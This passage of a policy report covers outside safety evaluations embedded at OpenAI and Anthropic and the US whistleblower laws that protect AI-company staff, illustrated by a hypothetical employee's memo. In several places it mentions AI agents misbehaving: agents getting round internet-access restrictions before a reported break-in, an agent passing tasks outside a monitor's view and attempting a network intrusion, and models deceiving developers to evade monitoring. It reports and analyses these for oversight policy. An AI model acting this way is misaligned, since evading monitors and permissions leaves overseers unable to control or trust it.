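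The White House accord that Brockman signed later that month asked for less than Altman's pledge, since a developer can work with an independent auditor or evaluator without giving anyone free access inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in a thezvi blog post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that OpenAI presented its November pilot as a way of meeting the accord and did not mention the pledge. He thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord but clearly falls short of the pledge.

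OpenAI announced the pilot on 16 November. OpenAI chose four organisations with quite different tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and staff | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two public reports; Apollo may explain what it could not assess |
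| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then probably its monitors | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | No fee; no publication of results on internal-only models; unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee |
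| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A continuing collaboration | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of them |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring each of its attempts at a task, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. It is a natural place to look for misbehaviour because a model can learn to get the score without doing the task. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run and read transcripts and monitoring records, including to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

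Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, although a company that might sell itself to OpenAI is an odd choice to assess it. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, since fixing a fault that Goodfire finds in a training run is useful even if the public never hears of it.

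The most direct evidence on whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise comes from two of the assessors. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. These criticisms are more convincing because both organisations had good reason to be polite about a company that had just given them access.

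In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other about their work. She argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots, and that an "employee" who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would hardly be an employee. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

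OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

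"Employee-like" is vague, and OpenAI could fairly point out that need-to-know rules such as tenting also deny many of its own employees wide access. Slack contains personal matters, legal advice and details of unreleased products, so OpenAI has real reasons not to open all of it to outside assessors. But an ordinary employee can ask a colleague on another team what they are worried about without first telling the company. Internal messages are also the most likely place for an assessor to find warnings like the ones two employees sent executives before the Hugging Face break-in.

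The pilot also leaves a gap in subject matter. Charnock and colleagues recommended that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how the developer monitors its internal agents, how it secures them and limits their permissions, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's four assignments deal mostly with alignment and partly with monitoring. None focuses mainly on the agents' permissions, even though the break-in began when agents got round the restrictions on their internet access. Charnock and colleagues also wanted continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Six weeks and four months are a start, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI had no legal obligation to offer even this.

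### A remark from someone not on the list

Suppose Dana's company has admitted an assessor on terms like Apollo's. This time nobody has appointed her to answer the assessor's questions, and she is not on the approved list. She meets one of the assessor's staff in the canteen and says there is something they should know about the monitor. Her remark has to get through five steps before the public can read about the flaw.

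1. **Notification.** The assessor must bring the company in before having a substantive conversation with her. Dana may say nothing more once she hears this, because her managers would then know that she had approached an outsider. The company may also refuse to approve the conversation.
2. **Corroboration.** If they do talk, the assessor still can't publish what she said on her word alone. It can try to establish the flaw independently, for example by taking a sample of tasks that one agent handed to another and counting how many the monitor received. This fails if those records are outside the agreed scope and the company declines to open them.
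3. **Attestation.** If the assessor can't prove the flaw itself, it can ask for an attestation, a formal statement in which the company confirms what Dana said. The company can decline.
4. **Redaction.** The finding goes into a draft, and the company may ask to remove confidential details. It can't remove the finding merely because it is unfavourable, but a working description of how to slip an agent past the monitor is confidential by any standard.
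5. **Publication.** The report may come out after a delay that gives the company time to fix the flaw. Under a restriction like Transluce's, results about a model that the company uses only internally would not appear in it at all.

Attestation is a reasonable idea even though it gives the company a veto. People say careless things in canteens. Dana might be wrong about the monitor, or a colleague might have fixed it the previous week, and an assessor that published every rumour would soon lose its access and its reputation. Attestation also lets the assessor publish a fact without quoting the person who mentioned it. The drawback is that the company writes the statement, and could describe the flaw accurately in words that would alarm few readers, such as "Some delegated tasks were temporarily outside the scope of automated review."

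If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to Apollo's summary of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. Readers would then know that an employee had said something about monitoring that the company would not confirm. They wouldn't know whether it was trivial, and if the company had refused for an innocent reason, they might well imagine something worse than the truth.

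The second step is the most promising for Dana, because an assessor with a hint can investigate for itself. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes records from monitoring systems, so an assessor with similar access might find the gap within a day. A published finding based on those records would not have to mention her. However, the company knows from the first step that she wanted to talk, and it can probably guess what about. Whether the law would protect her if the company dismissed her for this depends on more than whether she was right.

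None of this is quick enough for a launch in nine days. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and a report about the flaw would reach the public long after the model did. A private warning from the assessor to executives or the board could still affect the launch. Transluce describes its escalation route as one for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions, though it can also raise "concerns" with the Safety and Security Committee. Most people would surely count an urgent danger as a concern, but it would be better for an agreement to cover urgent dangers explicitly and set a deadline for a response.

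### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The fullest example of redaction so far comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The project was not strictly a result of Anthropic's pledge, which came after it began, but it lasted longer than the pilot Transluce has agreed with OpenAI.

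METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

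That reason is more plausible here than it would be for most safety information. Evidence about how AI accelerates research at Anthropic could help rivals accelerate their own, which would work against the purpose of a safety report. The same evidence might also have been commercially valuable or embarrassing. Readers can't tell these motives apart without seeing the material that Anthropic removed.

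The public can still check some of the argument. Bot Mutiny reports METR's analysis of a combined benchmark score, which grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A sceptic who saw only these results could defend almost any position from "hardly any acceleration" to "nearly three times". METR's staff were better placed to judge because they had seen more evidence, and the public has to trust their judgment about what that evidence added.

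Trust is harder here because the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR's staff may not all have agreed, either. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the estimate of about two to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment. If someone on the team reached a different view from the same documents, an outsider can't tell whose reading was better.

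People tend to drop qualifications like these when they repeat the result. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Even so, it is much better to know that something was redacted. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. From these disclosures, readers can learn roughly what kinds of evidence exist, which conclusions rely on undisclosed evidence, and what a regulator or a member of Congress might usefully ask to see. Without them, the report would have appeared to make a confident estimate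 from rather thin evidence, or to include all the evidence there was.

METR's earlier reports show how important this right is. In its early 2026 report on several developers, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. That was METR's own judgment, and probably a fair one, but readers who saw no mention of redactions could not infer that there were none. By contrast, after METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its researcher Lucas Sato answered a question online by listing what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Most people would find that list reassuring.

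An evaluator can also review a developer's redactions on readers' behalf. When Anthropic published a report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) saw the material withheld from the public version and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. Such a review is valuable to readers who trust METR, and the withheld material stays out of public view.

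Private access also revealed a fact that Anthropic's public documents had obscured. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

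Anthropic's public statement was not false, since its own central estimate was below two, but the wording mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. No outsider could have made that argument from the public report alone. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and letting it publish its criticism.

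### The AEF-1 standard

Such reports are hard to compare because every evaluator has negotiated different terms and describes them in its own way. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI systems, has tried to address this with a published standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, such as the evaluator's access, its independence and how open it can be about its work. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report on the OpenAI pilot to document the conditions under which it worked.

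This is a promise to describe the terms in a standard way, and Transluce has not said that the terms meet the standard. The description should still be useful to someone comparing Transluce's findings with Apollo's, who would want to know in each case who chose the staff, who paid for what, which requests the company refused and who had final approval of the text. At present, readers have to gather the answers from announcements, footnotes and social media posts.

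OpenAI's statement that there are no standards for embedded evaluations is hard to assess. AEF-1 covers outside evaluation in general, but working inside a company raises problems that remote testing does not, such as how to treat remarks that evaluators overhear from staff. Apollo wrote its principles for embedded work, drawing on auditing in other high-stakes industries, and calls them a minimal starting point. Under these principles, the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. Some developers have also published principles. OpenAI may have meant that there is no agreement among these proposals.

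A standard adopted by evaluators doesn't bind the developers they assess. If Transluce insisted on better terms than OpenAI wanted to give, OpenAI could choose a less demanding evaluator, unless most credible evaluators insisted on the same minimum. An evaluator also can't report how its terms compare with a standard unless it is free to disclose them. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator would have needed OpenAI's written permission to do so.

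## What United States law protects

The United States has no general law that protects people who report danger or wrongdoing at work. Congress and the states have instead passed dozens of separate statutes, often after a scandal in one industry. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the fraud at the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Each statute protects only certain employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. Someone who doesn't meet all of these conditions can lose their job over an accurate and careful disclosure.

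Dana's memo can illustrate how the conditions work. Suppose the attached transcripts also show that the second agent, whose work the monitor never received, tried to break into another company's network. Her memo would then describe a dangerous model as well as a faulty monitor. She works in San Francisco for a privately owned developer with revenue of several billion dollars a year. In its published safety policy, the company promises to monitor all internal agents.

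### Which employees and dangers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules, set out in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bind companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They protect a "covered employee", one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

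Dana maintains a system for catching that kind of deception, so she is very probably a covered employee. A colleague in sales who came across the same transcripts would not be covered, nor would an independent contractor. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong for Dana's position but close to the truth for a contractor who sees something dangerous.

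Dana must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals either a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. She is still protected if her belief was reasonable but wrong.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

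- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition doesn't count a drop in share prices as property damage, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also leaves out many serious harms. For instance, if a chatbot encouraged hundreds of teenagers to hurt themselves in separate conversations, the harm would fall outside the definition because there would be no single incident.

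Dana's transcripts show an attempted cyberattack that no human was supervising, but an attack on one company might do far less than $1 billion of damage. Her lawyer would argue that an agent able to break into one network could break into a hospital's or a power company's, and the company's lawyer would call that speculation. Before sending the memo, Dana would have to guess which argument a judge would prefer.

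Dana could much more easily report a breach of SB 53. The law requires a large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of models. A company that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the promise to monitor all internal agents is part of that framework, Dana can report the broken promise as a legal violation without estimating how many people might die.

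SB 53 protects employees who report that a company has broken its own safety framework. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they describe the law as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Such reports may well be the kind safety staff most often have reason to make. Protecting them also partly addresses the worry that dangerous conduct at AI companies is often legal, since the law makes a company's own promises binding. But the company writes those promises, and it could replace "all internal agents" with "agents where appropriate" as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise less, because employees can report, and the state can penalise, a breach of any specific commitment.

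### Where an employee can send a report under SB 53

A covered employee is legally protected when she takes her information to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

This list has some surprising gaps. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public, but the office isn't on the list. An employee who reported there would have to rely on an older law for protection. The list doesn't mention compliance officers either, and one who investigates complaints may not be a covered employee, because the job may carry no responsibility for catastrophic risk. The board of directors presumably counts as having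 authority over Dana, though the law doesn't mention boards. Courts may read the list generously because the legislature told them to interpret the act liberally.

Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. To use it, Dana needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach. The company must update her every month on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. OpenAI's published policy lets its Compliance team decide whether a safety concern goes to the board's safety committee, but under SB 53 directors must receive some account of such reports whatever Compliance thinks of them. A quarterly update won't help with a launch in nine days, though, and the law doesn't require the directors to act.

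SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about these rights, through either a workplace notice or a written notice that each employee acknowledges every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the notices and the protection for internal reports but found the law inadequate overall. The notices could help even if nobody sues, because an employee who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement may not realise that she can still write to the Attorney General.

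From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. No frontier developer in AIWI's comparison publishes such figures, so even a simple count would be new. The figures will be hard to interpret, though, because they will leave out reports that employees made only to their company or to federal officials, and a low count might mean either that there were few problems or that few employees dared to report them. The Attorney General must also withhold anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, which could rule out most of the interesting detail because there are so few frontier developers.

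### Proof and remedies under SB 53

If Dana's company fires her three weeks after the memo, she has to show that the memo was probably a contributing factor. It needn't be the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

These rules remove much of the advantage that at-will employment gives an employer. A company that accused Dana of mishandling sensitive information would need to produce the rule and show how she broke it, and preferably also show that it had dismissed others for the same thing.

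Dana can ask a court for a temporary order before the case ends, and the judge should grant an appropriate one if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

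The financial threat to the company is modest. The penalties of up to $1 million apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and framework violations, but not to retaliation. The whistleblower rules don't provide extra back pay or mention the employee's equity. They also don't forbid compulsory arbitration, and federal law generally overrides state bans on it. If Dana's employment contract requires private arbitration, the company's evidence might never become public.

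Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic supported it, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets but argues that the law should have gone further. To guard confidential information, SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or people inside the company, exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and directs the Attorney General to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government.

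### The older laws

#### California Labor Code section 1102.5

California has long protected employees who report lawbreaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) explains that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. SB 53 explicitly keeps this protection for people who don't meet its own definition of a covered employee. Dana's colleague in sales would therefore be protected when reporting that the company had broken its published framework, but not when reporting that it was doing something dangerous but legal.

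The older California law is better for Dana in one respect, because it presumes that a punishment was retaliation if it came within 90 days of a protected report, until the employer produces evidence against it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress copy this rule. SB 53 has no such presumption of its own, so Dana's lawyer would probably sue under both laws.

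But section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A developer could argue that the transcripts were trade secrets and that it fired Dana for sending them to the Attorney General. SB 53 has no such exception. This makes it more useful to safety staff, because their evidence is often hard to separate from details of how a model works.

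#### The trade-secret immunity

Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) bars a company from using trade-secret law against someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. The immunity applies to any individual, including someone who works for an outside evaluator.

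The provision only limits liability under trade-secret law. The company can still fire Dana, and it may be able to sue her for breach of contract, since the provision doesn't mention contract claims. It also wouldn't protect her if she reported a danger that broke no law.

#### SEC Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17, the basis of the OpenAI whistleblowers' 2024 complaint, prohibits anyone from hindering a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and listed companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

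The rule lets Dana write to the SEC if, for example, her employer raised money by telling investors that it monitored every agent. If the company fired her for reporting this, the Dodd-Frank Act would let her sue for double back pay. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so she would need to write to the SEC before the company fired her. The rule does not cover a memo that is only about public safety.

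#### Sarbanes-Oxley and a stock-market listing

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other types of fraud, or breaches of SEC rules. They may report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Google and Meta are already listed, and xAI's staff would come under the act once its parent company, SpaceX, listed its shares, as it planned to do in June 2026.

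A listing would help AI safety staff only to a limited extent, because the act concerns what a company tells its investors. Dana's memo might qualify if her employer had told shareholders that it monitored all its agents and she reasonably believed it was deceiving them. If the company had made no such claim, a memo describing the same danger would probably not qualify. But listed companies have to discuss their risks in public filings, so a listing would give employees more statements to compare with what they see at work.

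Coverage under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also depended on which company formally employs the whistleblower. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

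#### The National Labor Relations Act

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and can protect them when they talk to reporters. But it excludes supervisors, which could rule out many senior researchers. Also, a complaint that a model is dangerous to the public is not usually about working conditions. The OpenAI employees who signed the petition to slow AI development were acting together, but the pace of development mostly concerns the company's product. A joint demand for clear rules on when staff may talk to evaluators would have a better chance of protection, because such rules affect what the company can discipline them for.

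In 2023 the board that enforces the act ruled that employers could not offer severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. The ruling could help departing staff who aren't supervisors, but the board often reverses such decisions when its political majority changes.

### The same memo to four recipients

Suppose Dana sends the memo, with transcripts, to only one person. Suppose also, for the table, that her company's SB 53 framework contains the promise to monitor all internal agents.

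| Law | Her manager | California's Attorney General | METR | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected | Protected, unless the company shows the transcripts were trade secrets | Not protected | Not protected |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Hardly relevant | Immune from trade-secret claims, but not from dismissal | Probably no immunity | No immunity |
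| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No help | No help, since it covers only contact with the SEC | No help | No help |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company is listed and the memo reports fraud | Not protected, since the agency must be federal | Not protected | Not protected |
| National Labor Relations Act | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Uncertain, since the company has had no chance to respond | Probably protected if the company has failed to respond | Not protected | Not protected |

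Much of Dana's protection depends on where the company made its promise. If the promise appeared only in a blog post, she would have to show that she reasonably feared a catastrophe. Section 1102.5 might not help her unless the agent's attempted break-in was illegal, which is uncertain because computer crime laws generally require a person to have acted intentionally.

Sending the memo to all four at once could weaken her position. The copies to her manager and the Attorney General would still be protected disclosures, but those to METR and the journalist would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her, and it could try to prove that it would have dismissed her for that reason alone.

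### Employees whose job is to talk to evaluators

Neither the laws in the table nor the pending federal bill names a private evaluator as a protected recipient. A recipient's expertise makes no legal difference, even though METR may understand Dana's transcripts far better than anyone in the Attorney General's office.

An employee could argue that information given to METR eventually reaches the government. METR's president sent written testimony to the Senate after the Hugging Face break-in. But the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a similar argument in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing had dismissed two auditors who talked to a Seattle newspaper, and they argued that news stories can lead to government investigations. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to the recipients it lists. The argument might be slightly stronger under the trade-secret immunity,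 which covers disclosures made to officials "directly or indirectly", but relying on it would be risky because METR was free to do something else with the information.

Staff who deal with evaluators therefore have to rely on their employer's permission. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed say they had it. If they did, the dismissals look unfair but aren't necessarily illegal, because an at-will employer can generally fire someone for doing her job as instructed.

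Even if a court accepted Korbak's whole account, he would have shown only that OpenAI fired him for talking to METR, which no whistleblower statute clearly protects. He would have a stronger claim if he had also told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework, and if that report had contributed to his dismissal. Balesni might also be able to rely on his conversations with executives and board members, depending on what he told them.

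An employee in this position can protect herself somewhat by reporting any serious problem to her manager in writing before discussing it with the evaluator. SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the company promises in its framework to share test results with METR and then hides one, the employee may be safer reporting this to the Attorney General than sending the result to METR herself.

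Evaluators' own staff have even less protection. Gitau and colleagues observe that these researchers might discover that a developer had reported its test results selectively, yet they don't work for the developer. SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing risks and doesn't specify who must employ her, so a METR researcher could argue that she is covered. A court would probably disagree, because the surrounding rules deal with a developer's workplace and staff.

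Laws that require audits could help protect employees who supply safety information, even if those laws don't mention whistleblowers. A company will find it harder to accuse an employee of leaking information that it had a legal duty to supply. Illinois has passed a law that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit each year starting in 2028, and a federal proposal would make them give licensed auditors unredacted material.

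### Cases that could test these laws

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI could show how California's courts treat an AI employee who complained about safety. SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, so he has to rely on older law. That makes his case harder, because section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, and an unsafe chatbot may not be illegal. If Kim loses on that point, the case would show why SB 53 was needed but little about how well it works.

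The 2024 complaint to the SEC could have tested Rule 21F-17, but the agency hasn't disclosed whether it acted. A complaint to the Attorney General under SB 53 could also go unnoticed by the public, because such reports are exempt from public records requests.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It has a companion bill in the House. The Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and a year later the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the latest action.

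In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment will become law only if the final bill includes it.

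The proposal would cover employees and independent contractors, including former ones, at any business that uses AI. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. They could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
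- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The last of these closely matches the memo Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote about OpenAI's defences against foreign spies.

An employee would complain first to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would be much like SB 53's. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

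The main argument for the bill is that many AI dangers involve no violation of the law. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example, since it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen it and warned a government body. Congress already protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and courts have never required the danger to be catastrophic. SB 53 has closed some of this gap in California, but the bill would cover every state and has no 50-person threshold.

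The bill also has unusually broad support. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the committee. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* attributes some of the Republican interest to conservatives' growing suspicion of large technology companies and to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements.

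The bill is also open to reasonable objections. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a bank's software for assessing loans, so it would affect many employers that have nothing to do with frontier models. An employee could also give sensitive material to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and some of their offices keep secrets better than others. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Sarbanes-Oxley already allows reports to any member of Congress and companies have operated under that rule for more than two decades.

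Some supporters of the bill also want changes. Gitau and colleagues would delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. An employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. The wording arguably makes sense for reports to regulators, since every frontier developer knowingly manages some dangerous capabilities and an employee shouldn't necessarily report each one. But it fits internal reports badly. Dana's memo may be the first her manager hears of the problem, so the company hasn't yet failed to respond.

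Gitau and colleagues also worry about lost equity. Median pay for an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court calculated double back pay from the cash portion alone, an engineer out of work for a year would recover roughly a normal year's total pay. She might get nothing for shares she would have earned later, or for the rise in their value. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows claims for lost equity, but courts have treated such losses as speculative, and an employee deciding whether to speak needs to know in advance whether she could recover them.

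The bill wouldn't protect any public disclosures or offer cash awards like those the SEC pays. People who depend on their employer for a visa could still lose the right to remain in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work while their complaint is pending, because a court victory two years later would come too late.

### New York, Illinois and the risk of federal preemption

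New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have to publish safety information and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* do not mention whistleblowers.

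The lack of such a section may matter little to staff in New York, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Dana would need to show much less about the scale of the danger if she worked in Manhattan rather than San Francisco. But she wouldn't have SB 53's guaranteed anonymous channel, and the New York law doesn't list private evaluators or journalists as recipients either.

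RAISE's supporters can point to its faster reporting deadline and its penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Each new duty also gives employees another kind of violation to report. Opponents of separate state laws object that companies would have to follow several overlapping sets of rules for the same models. Illinois has since added another set. Its whistleblower rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the rules forbid developers to stop covered employees from disclosing violations of the state's AI law or to punish them for doing so, and require large developers to provide an anonymous reporting process.

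Congress could override much of this. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, this would probably affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but they cover reports of violations of federal AI laws and lack SB 53's anonymous channel and its duty to notify staff of their rights.

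SB 53's employment rules might survive preemption, because a rule against firing whistleblowers doesn't obviously regulate the development of a model. But Dana's strongest claim is that her company broke the framework SB 53 requires it to follow. If Congress blocked that requirement, she would have to prove a catastrophic danger instead. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but considers it harmful overall because of what it would do to state laws. A coalition that supports Grassley's bill had already urged Congress, in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), never to trade whistleblower protections for preemption.

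## What European Union and British law protects

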